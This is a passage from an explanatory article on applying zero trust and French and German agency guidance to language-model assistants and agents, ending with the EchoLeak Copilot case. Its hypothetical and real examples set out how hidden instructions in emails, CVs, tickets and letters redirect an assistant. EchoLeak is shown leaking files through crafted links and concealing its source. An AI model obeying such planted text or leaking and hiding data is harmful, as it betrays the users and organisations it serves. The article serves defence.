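# Zero-trust and high-assurance security for large language model deployment

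## What zero trust means and why language models strain it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request for access, rather than trusting users, devices or programs because of their location on the network. It was developed for ordinary office networks, and security agencies now recommend it for systems built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. On its own, such a model can only write, but many organisations connect it to mail, files and databases. A system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through such tools is called an agent. Each request the model makes to run an outside function, such as sending an email or querying a database, is a tool call. Anyone who misleads an agent can use its tools to do harm.

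### From the perimeter to the single request

Network defence used to concentrate on the perimeter. A firewall blocked outsiders, but anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of machines. An attacker who got past the perimeter could therefore move from one machine to the next with little to stop them. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) count this "lateral movement" among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. Remote offices, home working and cloud services have also left many organisations without a single perimeter to defend. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on the perimeter in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

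Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on a network that defenders assume is already compromised. Least privilege means that each user or program gets only the access its current task needs. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) starts from the same premise, "assume breach", according to the German government notice *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, from NKCS.

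In zero trust, a subject is a person, device or automatic process that asks for access. A resource is what the subject wants to reach, such as a file, an application or a printer. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. Rose and colleagues compare these two components to airport security, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then considered equally trustworthy. The boarding area is an "implicit trust zone". Zero trust shrinks such zones by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource.

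In ANSSI's *Modèle Zero Trust* (2025), a paper from France's national cybersecurity agency, the decision rests on attribute-based access control. A purely role-based system gives a subject whatever bundle of permissions goes with a job. An attribute-based system compares each request with rules about the subject (role, clearance), the resource (classification, owner) and the context (time, place, the state of the device). ANSSI illustrates this with an employee called Alice, who wants to open a file-sharing application. With NIST's components filled in, her request runs as follows:

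1. Alice's request reaches the enforcement point, and she proves her identity with more than one factor, for instance a hardware token and a PIN.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request and the result of the login to the decision point.
3. The decision point gathers the attributes: Alice's role and login method, the sensitivity of the application, and the fact that she is asking during working hours from an office computer with current security updates.
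4. One part of the decision point, the policy engine, applies the rules and logs its decision. Another part, the policy administrator, instructs the enforcement point to open an encrypted channel.
5. Alice gets a session, a connection on which her role governs which files she may open.
6. Monitoring continues. Alice tries several times to open files outside her rights, her confidence score falls, and the system closes the session and rejects her new requests.

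Letting Alice's role govern what she does during a session is a compromise. In the pure form of zero trust, the decision point would evaluate every action. ANSSI also accepts a mixed form, in which the subject is trusted implicitly for a limited time, and notes that checking each action can slow access unacceptably. This choice matters more for agents than for Alice because an agent may make many tool calls in one session.

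Access decisions can also take past behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues suggest that if a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, a system that tracks past behaviour may raise an alert when the requests suddenly exceed 100. A system that judged each request alone could approve all of them.

Both agencies also want to separate the control plane, where the policy components exchange decisions and settings, from the data plane, which carries the organisation's work. This separation is meant to stop ordinary traffic from changing the rules, but a language model has no equivalent.

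### ANSSI's reservations

Vendors promote zero trust enthusiastically, but ANSSI has urged caution for years. *Zero Trust model* (2021), an early ANSSI position paper, warned that immature products invite configuration errors and can give companies a false sense of security. The agency's 2025 paper maintains this objection. It treats zero trust as part of defence in depth, a strategy of several successive barriers, and not as a replacement for perimeter defence. An organisation that sees the two as rivals could end up less secure. Rose and colleagues likewise expect most organisations to run a mixture of both indefinitely.

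An organisation also cannot simply buy zero trust. ANSSI points out that the term refers to a security model and does not define the security functions of products sold under that label. A buyer has to examine what each product does and where it departs from the theory.

The false sense of security comes largely from the attributes. A decision point that consults a stored copy of Alice's record will miss an attacker who took over her account after the last update. Confidence scores based on behaviour need long tuning, and in the worst case they let intruders through while the organisation believes it is safe. ANSSI therefore wants access rules based on attributes that the organisation can keep current and whose quality it knows, with the confidence score as an additional criterion. ANSSI's shorter summary, *Zero Trust Model* (2025), gives a dozen recommendations for adopting the model in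 a controlled, gradual way.

### One stream for instructions and data

Whistling into a telephone could once control the switch, because control commands travelled on the same channel as voices. Moving the commands to a separate channel ended this. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) uses that history to explain a large family of software flaws in which a computer treats data as commands. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types database commands into a web form field meant for a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command so that the database never treats the visitor's text as an instruction.

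Language models have a related flaw with no comparable cure. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions hidden in text it was given as data. David C explains the mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. The model has no such boundary. It processes the prompt as one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a small unit of language. For example, a recruiter's system might tell a model to score CVs against a job description. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model can follow that line as a command.

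Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious content. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder, but doubts that blocking known phrases helps much, since an attacker can endlessly reword an attack. David C also predicts that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, currently sees "no single bullet proof solution" for attacks hidden in websites, emails or code, as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

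Zero trust is also harder to apply to a language model because the model may respond differently to the same text from one run to the next. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software developers, describes an agent that fetches a report from a public issue tracker and wraps it in a note that the text is for information only. The model will sometimes treat an instruction in the report as information and sometimes carry it out. One successful test is therefore weak evidence about the next run, and an attacker who fails can try again.

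### The confused deputy

An agent also acts with someone else's permissions, a problem that predates language models by decades. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

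Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy favours capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

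Suppose Alice has an email assistant that can use her account to read her inbox, search her files and send messages. An outsider emails her about an invoice, and further down, the message includes a request to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. When Alice asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the model reads the hostile message with the others, treats the request as part of its task, and calls the file search and then the mail tool.

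The zero trust controls work as designed at each call. The assistant presents valid credentials, Alice's role allows her to open the contract and send mail, the calls come at ten in the morning, and her computer is up to date. The decision point approves both calls, and the log records that Alice's account opened a file and sent a message. A check against past behaviour might catch the export of a hundred contracts, but probably not of one. Authentication establishes which account made the request, and authorisation establishes that the account is allowed to make it, but neither establishes who wanted it made.

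Rose and colleagues warned of a similar problem in 2020, when they wrote that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform. They were concerned with automated tools for managing network security, but a language model that reads email from strangers gives far more people the chance to try the same trick.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness in real workplace tools. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack through Jira, a program for tracking work, in a setup where messages from the public automatically became Jira tickets. A crafted ticket contained instructions for the model to search for strings that begin like a common kind of login token and post them in a public comment. The attack relied on what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and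 a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. Removing any one lowers the risk considerably.

Hardy's remedy only partly applies to language models. A programmer can write into a compiler which authority each operation should use, but a language model receives Alice's request and the stranger's request as one text and keeps no reliable record of which led to a tool call. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and puts the main defence outside it, in conventional software that limits the agent's actions whatever the model has read. One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's text.

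Under attribute-based access control, the decision point would need an attribute showing that Alice's assistant has just read a stranger's mail. ANSSI's scheme allows for such an attribute, but other software would have to supply it reliably. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, because an assistant that loses access to Alice's files whenever it opens outside mail cannot use those files to draft a reply. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

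### Three demands and two layers

The agencies' advice on such systems fits under three demands: traceability, compartmentalisation and continuous supervision. This grouping is unofficial. The nearest official statement is ANSSI and BSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which calls for limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead divide the material into explicit verification, least privilege and continuous monitoring. For explicit verification, they want every input and output to be formally verified, which is hard to picture for free text because no precise test separates a harmless message from a hostile one.

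Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who or what caused an action, with which inputs and under whose authority. An ordinary access log provides only part of this information. In Alice's case, it would record her account name and the time, but not the message that triggered the assistant's action. David C suggests that operators log enough to spot suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Rose and colleagues note that stored monitoring data becomes a target. A log of everything an assistant has read would contain much of Alice's correspondence.

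Compartmentalisation means dividing a system so that an attacker who compromises one part does not gain access to the others. Network segments separate groups of machines, and sandboxes isolate individual programs. An agent can also run in a sandbox, but the sandbox only separates it from what is outside. If the sandbox contains a file of passwords and lets the agent browse untrusted websites, an attacker can still steal the passwords.

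Continuous supervision means monitoring a running system, with people or mechanisms able to intervene and stop it. One example is the system that closed Alice's session after her repeated attempts. A monitor that only files a report for the next morning does not meet this requirement, because by then the contract is already outside the organization.

High assurance is confidence in a particular security property, based on evidence an outsider can check, such as a proof, an independent evaluation or a cryptographically signed statement of which software a machine is running. The assurance covers only that property. For example, an evaluator might establish beyond reasonable doubt that an enforcement point blocks mail to unknown addresses without knowing how easily a stranger can fool the model behind it.

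The orchestration and assurance layers handle much of this work. The orchestration layer is the software that routes requests between users, models, data and tools, and applies permissions to them. If every tool call passes through it, it is the natural place for an enforcement point. The assurance layer is the set of checks, records and evaluations that provide evidence that the other layers behave as required. For Alice's assistant, the orchestration layer could block sending a contract to an address she has never used, and the assurance layer would have to provide evidence that the block works regardless of what the model has just read.

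## The French and German guidance for language-model systems

Organisations in France and Germany can start from two official advisory documents when deciding which actions an assistant may take on its own, which connections it gets and what its log contains. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French agency ANSSI, contains 35 recommendations, numbered R1 to R35. A joint paper that ANSSI and its German counterpart, BSI, published in August 2025 applies zero trust to language-model systems through six design principles.

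### What ANSSI set out to protect

ANSSI wrote the 2024 guide for four uses: summarising documents, retrieving information or generating text from a collection of documents, chatbots, and writing code. The agency treats such a system first as a business application that needs the same basic security as any other, then adds measures specific to AI. Of the guide's 35 recommendations, 17 apply throughout the system's life, 12 apply to training, deployment or daily production, and six cover AI-generated code, services open to the public and tools run by other companies.

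ANSSI sorts AI-specific attacks into three classes taken from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. In a manipulation attack, an attacker sends malicious queries to a running system to get unexpected answers, trigger dangerous actions or put it out of service. In an infection attack, an attacker alters the training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular query can set off. In an exfiltration attack, an attacker steals information from a running system, such as training data, users' queries or the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

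The stranger's email about an invoice does not fit neatly into these classes. Alice typed an innocent query, but hostile text in her mail led to a contract being leaked. The attack used manipulation to achieve exfiltration, and Alice, who sent the query, was not the attacker. ANSSI covers this case in the attack scenarios it outlines. In one, an attacker controls an outside resource and returns a malicious response that the model takes in. In another, the attacker controls a plugin, a component that connects the model to other software, and inserts malicious code into the body of an email.

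Three of ANSSI's six scenarios happen before the system has any users: a poisoned data source, a backdoor planted in the development environment, and a hijacked outside testing service. This is why so much of the guide concerns files and developers' accounts. For instance, loading a model file in some formats, such as pickle, can run code hidden inside it, so in R6 ANSSI wants developers to use formats that keep parameters separate from executable code. In R21, it advises against retraining a model in production, where hostile users could influence what it learns.

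Security specialists commonly aim to protect confidentiality (no one reads what they should not), integrity (no one alters the system or its data unnoticed) and availability (the system works when people need it). ANSSI adds traceability, which is meant to establish who is accountable for actions on the system and help explain its results, so that staff can investigate an incident and repair the damage.

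The behavior of language models is a good reason to give traceability equal rank. An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by entering the same input again. A language model may show nothing wrong on a repeat run, so the record made at the time may be the only evidence left. But ANSSI asks for more than a log can provide, because it uses the CNIL's definition of explicability, which includes identifying the criteria behind a result. A log can show that the stranger's email was in the prompt, but not that the model acted because of it.

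### Keeping the parts separate

Nobody can apply access rights inside a trained model. A model sometimes reproduces text close to its training data, so ANSSI advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a model could extract the data it was trained on. The model is therefore as sensitive as that data, and R18 recommends training it only on material that all its users may legitimately see. Documents that only some users may see belong in a separate database, where software can check a user's access rights before releasing them.

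Under R12, training, deployment and production each have their own environment, with separate networks, servers, storage, accounts and passwords. ANSSI's reason is that different people usually work in each environment. A contractor who prepares training data should not have access to the machines that answer officials' questions, and neither should an attacker who steals the contractor's password. R28 adds a boundary around the whole AI system, so that someone who takes it over cannot move on to payroll or the mail server.

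R16 extends this separation to hardware. Language models usually run on GPUs, and sensitive data may pass through GPU memory. ANSSI recommends GPUs that serve only the AI system, though models with the same sensitivity and security requirements may share them. If one physical machine hosts several virtual machines, the software that runs them should also serve only the AI system, or the hardware should at least restrict which GPU memory each virtual machine can access. Under R16, an organisation's GPUs may sit idle while another department waits for computing time.

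These boundaries would not have protected Alice's contract, because the assistant sent it through a connection that the organisation had set up on purpose. In R26, which covers such connections, ANSSI wants the organisation to document and approve every interaction between the AI system and other applications, and to filter, encrypt, authenticate and log the traffic. The other application must check authorisation as well as identity.

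### Filters and records

In R25, ANSSI recommends filtering both the model's inputs and its outputs. The filters should detect malicious queries and queries unrelated to the organisation's business, as well as responses that contain sensitive material, such as private details or project references, or information about the model itself. ANSSI also recommends a maximum response length, which limits how much an attacker can extract at once, and plain text answers without the model's internal scores. It presents filtering as one layer of defence in depth, since some hostile queries will get through.

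For traceability, R29 lists six things to log:

- the user's query;
- the processing of that query before it goes to the model;
- calls to plugins;
- calls for additional data;
- the processing by the output filters;
- the response to the user.

ANSSI insists on clearly distinguishing what the user typed from what the model received, because software often reformats and extends a query before passing it to the model. In Alice's case, the model receives the developer's instructions, her request and the full text of perhaps twenty emails. With both versions in the log, an investigator can find the email that contained the hostile instruction.

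R29's list of events omits human approvals. Without a record of what Alice saw and accepted, nobody can establish whether she approved sending the contract or the assistant sent it by itself. ANSSI also reminds organisations of the CNIL's rules on personal data in logs, particularly on how long they may keep it. The agency refers to its general logging guide for the design of the logging system, which would have to prevent an intruder from rewriting the records.

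### Actions that need a person

R9 is the strictest limit on what an AI system may do. ANSSI wants organisations to configure the system so it cannot carry out critical actions automatically. Its business examples are bank transactions, the production of public content and actions with a physical impact on people. Its computer administration examples include changing network settings, creating users with high privileges and deploying virtual machines. The system may prepare such an action, but a person has to validate it, for instance on a screen that shows the pending action.

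In R27, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting the automatic actions that result when an AI system handles uncontrolled inputs, such as emails or data from the internet. Under R9, Alice's assistant could create a calendar entry on its own, because the action is hardly critical. Under R27, the organisation has a reason to stop even that once the assistant has read a stranger's email. The recommendation resembles the rule from the exchange between Willison and Bista, under which a model loses privileges while it processes someone else's text. ANSSI does not specify how strict the limits should be, so an organisation could satisfy the wording of R27 with rather weak ones.

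Under R15, organisations should have a way to keep working without the AI system if it fails or gives inconsistent answers. Continuous supervision depends on this contingency plan, because a security team can stop a misbehaving assistant only if the organisation can work without it. If staff no longer know how to find their own files, someone senior will probably want to delay the shutdown.

### The joint risk analysis of February 2025

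Between the two documents, ANSSI led a broader analysis for the AI Action Summit in Paris, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). The partners that signed it include BSI and the British, Italian, Norwegian and South Korean authorities. The French edition, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), lists five French contributors: the CNIL, the computer science institute INRIA, the testing laboratory LNE, the state's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD.

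The signatories urge organisations to match their precautions to the risk of each use. According to Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*, their main recommendations are to assess risks, map the supply chain, monitor systems continuously and safeguard critical applications. The supply chain includes everyone who provides a model, dataset or software library.

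An organisation has to analyse its own risks before it can apply R9, because ANSSI gives examples of critical actions but no general test for recognising one. The same action can be trivial in one office and dangerous in another. Deleting a file may set a press office back ten minutes, but in a court registry it may destroy evidence. R2 of the 2024 guide calls for this risk analysis, which covers the direct and indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers on users.

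### Six principles for zero trust

The joint paper is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". ANSSI's list of its publications, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates it 11 August 2025, but the paper's own page on the agency's site dates it 12 May 2026. ANSSI and BSI wrote it for system architects, operators and authorities in both countries. They concentrate on the application level, meaning the system around the model, and do not prescribe particular technologies.

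They aim to reduce the risk of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which correspond roughly to manipulation, infection and exfiltration in the 2024 guide. "Evasion" fits Alice's case better than "manipulation". According to The Decoder, BSI uses it for instructions hidden in otherwise harmless material, so it covers attacks in which the user has done nothing wrong.

One principle in the ANSSI and BSI guidance is authentication and authorisation, which includes limiting access rights. An ordinary application mainly has to identify its users, but an agent also has its own account, and each tool it calls may have one too. Limiting access therefore requires deciding whose rights apply when an assistant opens a file for Alice. If the assistant can read the whole archive and the model decides what to show her, a well-worded request may cause it to release anything in the archive. Conventional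 software can prevent this by checking Alice's rights before a file reaches the model, so that no wording can obtain a file she isn't allowed to open.

R35 of the 2024 guide recommends reviewing the access rights of third-party AI tools when an organisation activates them, and regularly afterwards, for example every month. Default settings may be too open, and a product update can change who has access to what without anyone noticing.

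The principle of input and output restrictions covers what reaches the model and what leaves it. For a chatbot, this mostly means filters like those in R25. An agent's output also includes tool calls, which are much easier to restrict than prose. Software can refuse any email to an address outside an approved list, or any request for more than five files, without judging whether a sentence is hostile.

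R28 puts a boundary around the AI system as a whole, but sandboxing can go further. An agent also needs boundaries within the system, for instance between the code it runs and the passwords its mail tool uses. Material from one user's session should not carry over into another's, because an instruction hidden in a document could then take effect in the session of a user with more privileges.

The principle of monitoring, reporting and controlling comes closest to continuous supervision. In R29, ANSSI was mainly concerned with reconstructing events afterwards, whereas this principle requires someone to learn of an unusual series of tool calls in time to stop it.

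Threat intelligence means collecting information about attackers' current methods and adjusting defences to it. None of the 35 recommendations of 2024 deals with it specifically. R23 recommends security tests before a system goes into production, but a defence that passes may later fail against a new attack method. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency response team, calls for regularly reassessing the threats that generative AI poses and faces, because attackers and organisations are quickly changing how they use it.

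Awareness, the last of the six principles, applies to everyone who uses or oversees the system. In 2024 ANSSI had treated it mainly as a matter for programmers, and R32 recommends teaching them the risks of AI-generated code. An official who approves an assistant's emails also needs to know that a file can contain instructions to the assistant. Otherwise, an unexpected attachment will look like a helpful addition.

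The joint paper adds zero trust as a framework for agents, which the earlier guide lacked. ANSSI's 2024 guide covers a system that answers queries and sometimes calls a plugin. Zero trust suits an agent better because the agent's rights, surroundings and inputs may change with each action. The two agencies also recommend human supervision of critical decisions, which is looser than R9. Under R9, a person must approve an action before it happens, whereas a supervisor may watch several agents and step in when something looks wrong, by which time a bank transfer may already have gone through.

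### A ministry's document assistant

Suppose a ministry gives its officials an assistant that retrieves files and drafts emails. The ministry uses an existing model and does not train it on internal files, because some are restricted to certain offices (R18). It keeps the internal files in a searchable database with access rights (R8). The system has its own network zone (R28) and GPUs (R16). Developers work in a separate environment with separate accounts (R12), and specialists attack the system before launch to find weaknesses (R23).

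An official called Nadia has to answer an association that has applied for a grant.

1. Nadia logs in and asks for a draft reply based on the association's file. A filter checks her request (R25), and the system logs it word for word (R29).
2. The software adds search terms and drafting instructions. The log keeps this longer version as well, because it is part of what the model will read (R29).
3. The assistant searches the database. Before a file goes to the model, the database checks that the connection is legitimate and that Nadia may read the file (R8, R26). The log records the request for additional data (R29).
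4. One file is a letter from the association. Someone has hidden a line in it telling the assistant to attach the ministry's assessments of rival applicants. The letter is an uncontrolled input, so the assistant may now write a draft but may not send, share or delete anything by itself (R27).
5. The model follows the hidden line and asks for the assessments. Nadia may read them, so the database releases them. An output filter looks for sensitive information in the draft and its attachments and may or may not recognise them (R25).
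6. The draft arrives in Nadia's folder, with the recipient and the attachments in plain view. She removes the attachments and sends the reply herself (R9, if the ministry counts such letters as critical, and R27 in any case).
7. Nadia reports the strange draft. The security team finds the hidden line in the log and switches the assistant off while it looks for similar letters. Nadia's office goes back to the ordinary search function and writes its own emails (R15).

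In this example, the assessments stay in the ministry even though the model fails completely. The access check does not help, because Nadia is authorized to access the files. The filter might stop the leak, but the reliable safeguard is that the assistant has no permission to send mail after reading the letter.

That protection works only if the software can identify the letter as external. ANSSI names emails and internet data as examples of uncontrolled inputs, but the association's letter may have arrived six weeks ago, and a colleague may have filed it in the ministry's own archive, where it looks like an internal document. R4 recommends mapping external data sources and assessing how far to trust each, which helps with a supplier's database but much less with a single letter. The ministry would have to label each document on arrival and keep that label through every copy and summary.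 ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, published in November 2026, covers this kind of system, in which software retrieves documents and adds them to the model's prompt, including the risks of accessing, selecting and using external information.

Nadia's check has limits too. She noticed the three attachments because her mail program displays them. A hidden line could instead tell the model to omit an unfavourable fact or insert a link to a website the attacker controls, a danger ANSSI mentions in its discussion of indirect attacks. Those changes are harder to see, and Nadia may check less carefully by her fortieth draft of the day.

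### Does R9 defeat the purpose of agents?

People buy agents so that they do not have to approve everything. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a later guide from a group of national security agencies, includes operation without continuous human intervention in its description of an agent. An agent that repairs a network overnight is valuable because the engineer can sleep. Under R9, the agent may diagnose the fault and write the repair, but it must then wake the engineer for approval.

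ANSSI justifies the restriction on the grounds that models are unpredictable and may produce false statements with no basis in real data. An organisation therefore cannot know in advance what a model will do with a firewall, even if it handled one well before. ANSSI relies on human discernment to catch the dangerous cases, and limits this requirement to actions with a major impact on the business or on the protection of assets and people. R9 would make sense even without attacks such as instructions hidden in emails.

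Under R9, an assistant can still do much office work, such as searching, comparing, translating, sorting and drafting, without touching anything on ANSSI's list. The objection is weak for this work, because the assistant saves hours of reading and writing and the approval takes a minute. The objection correctly describes payments and network administration, where R9 removes much of the benefit, as ANSSI intends. Whether that loss is justified depends on how often agents make serious mistakes in those tasks and how quickly someone can undo them. ANSSI gives no figures for either, and its examples do not separate actions that are easy to reverse from those that are not.

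Some of the other recommendations are harder to reconcile with current tools. R30 would prohibit automatically running AI-generated code in the development environment or adding it to a project's code store. A coding agent typically writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, so a team that followed R30 strictly would have to approve each attempt by hand. Running the code in a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection would remove much of the danger with far less disruption, but R30 makes no exception for it. A smaller difficulty is that ANSSI counts producing public content among the actions that may be critical, yet includes chatbots in the scope of the guide. For services open to the public, R33 recommends validating responses before users see them, without specifying that a person must do it.

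R9 also misses some dangers, because it applies to one action at a time. An agent might update a supplier's bank details in a register, which an organisation could easily classify as routine clerical work. A week later an accountant approves a payment to that supplier, and the money goes to a thief. The accountant's approval meets R9's requirement that a person validate critical actions, even though nobody validated the new bank details.

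More recent guidance allows more autonomy but retains the concern about permissions. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies behind the later guide as advising organisations to introduce agents step by step, starting with low-risk tasks. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for language models. The term means giving a system more functions, permissions or freedom than its task requires. The new ranking supports ANSSI's decision to target this risk, but it does not show whether a flat ban on automatic critical actions is the best remedy.

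### Status and uptake

ANSSI provides its recommendations "as is", bases them on the threats known in April 2024, and tells organisations to have their own administrators or security managers validate them before applying them. The joint principles are not mandatory either. The 2024 guide does, however, refer to some binding rules. French administrations must follow the state's cloud policy when they host a language-model system, and data protection law governs their logs whether or not they follow R29.

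There is some evidence that practitioners use ANSSI's 2024 guide. The AI working group at Campus Cyber, a French centre that brings together companies, public bodies and researchers in computer security, produced the *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), a manual for applying ANSSI's recommendations in public and private organisations. The manual is meant for readers ranging from security managers to data scientists and, according to its preface, does not cover agents. CERT-FR also refers to the 2024 guide in its overview of threats. ANSSI lists helping administrations and regulated operators secure their AI systems among its tasks.

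Germany's BSI followed the joint paper with a guide to countering evasion attacks. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run an existing model. Its measures include filters, carefully written prompts, zero trust and monitoring for unusual behaviour. BSI expects them to make attacks harder or reduce the damage.

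All this shows that the advice circulates among specialists and that the agencies keep building on it. It is poor evidence of compliance, because none of these publications reports how many ministries log their models' inputs or how many companies have removed an assistant's ability to send messages. On 30 October 2026, ANSSI published a separate guide to agents, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, in a series of short guides written mainly for security managers, architects and other experts.

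## EchoLeak: an office assistant that could be made to leak files

In the ministry example, the assessments of rival applicants stayed inside the ministry because the assistant could not send mail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, could not send mail on its own either, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to make it pass internal data to an outside server. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

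*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, describes an attack that starts with a single email. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or follow a link, though they do still have to use Copilot. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and other sources for relevant material, and the hostile email can be among the results.

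The claim that EchoLeak was first is fairly narrow, since it rests on Aim's researchers having removed the need for the user to click a link. Willison (2025) counts EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, where data leaked when the user clicked.

### Exposure, severity and repair

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, which is the text available to the model when it writes an answer. That included the chat history, the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. An attacker could not take the whole archive at once, but Copilot fetches material relevant to the question, so an employee who asked about a planned merger would have exposed the merger papers to the attack.

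Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both assessments. In both, the attack was simple to carry out over a network, needed no account or user action, and seriously damaged confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher partly because Microsoft, unlike the US database, judged that the damage spread from the flawed component to resources under a separate security authority.

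There is no sign that EchoLeak was used in a real attack or harmed anyone. Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem before it affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim knew of no victims, and three days after the disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. However, Microsoft's statement does not explain how the company checked, and a victim would have noticed little. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material, describes a prompt injection "weaponized" against a production system, but this refers to a demonstration by researchers on a real product.

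The repair took five months. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the work that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves beforehand. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter set of questions and answers, mentions that organisations could label sensitive data to restrict its use or configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options for restricting external communications, so the email setting may have arrived only with them.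 Aim considered most organisations at risk under the default configuration.

### The missing boundaries

The leak began when Copilot placed an outsider's email in the same context as the employee's question and the organisation's files. Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to block prompt injections, but it let this email through. Nothing then separated the email from the files, so instructions in the email could refer to the files.

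Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with an email in place of the user who named the billing file.

The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an outside web address with confidential data embedded in it. Microsoft's software was meant to remove outside links from answers, but it did not recognise all of them. The employee's browser then contacted the address automatically, as browsers do to load an image. A content security policy limited the browser to a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could itself contact outside servers, so the data could still get out.

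Copilot normally cites its sources, but the attacker could also make it omit the hostile email from the citations. The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image.

Each of these boundaries has a control that ordinary software can enforce. Most of these controls also have a weaker version that works only if the model behaves as intended.

| Missing boundary | Control outside the model | Version that relies on the model |
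|---|---|---|
| Outside email and internal files share one context | The search software leaves outside mail out of any answer that draws on internal files | Tags mark the email as untrusted, and the model is told to ignore commands inside them |
| An answer can contain an outside address | Software deletes every link and image that is not of an approved form and destination | The developer's instructions forbid the model to write such links |
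| The browser contacts an outside server by itself | The browser loads images only from servers that cannot pass requests on | None |
| An answer can conceal the email behind it | The search software records and displays every source it supplied | The model cites its own sources |

Judging from the published attack, any one of the first three controls in the middle column would have stopped the leak as Aim demonstrated it, while the fourth would only have helped someone discover it. Nobody has tested these controls on the Copilot of early 2025. Reddy and Gujral similarly match eight defences to the steps of the attack. They mention "our tests" beside the resulting table but also state that they ran no experiments.

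Reddy and Gujral overstate the effect of the tags when they describe them as a way to enforce "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted text, because the model may still follow a command in the untrusted text. Keeping outside mail out of the context is a much firmer protection, but Alice could then no longer ask for a comparison of a supplier's offer with her department's budget. Reddy and Gujral would admit external material when the user explicitly asks for it, which makes such comparisons possible again but leaves those requests open to the same attack.

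Blocking the routes by which data can leave disrupts less useful work, because hardly anyone needs an assistant's answer to load a picture from an unknown server. But an organisation has to find every such route, including ones that do not look like actions. It could follow ANSSI's R27 conscientiously and still not think of displaying an answer as one of the automatic actions to limit.

### What filters can and cannot do

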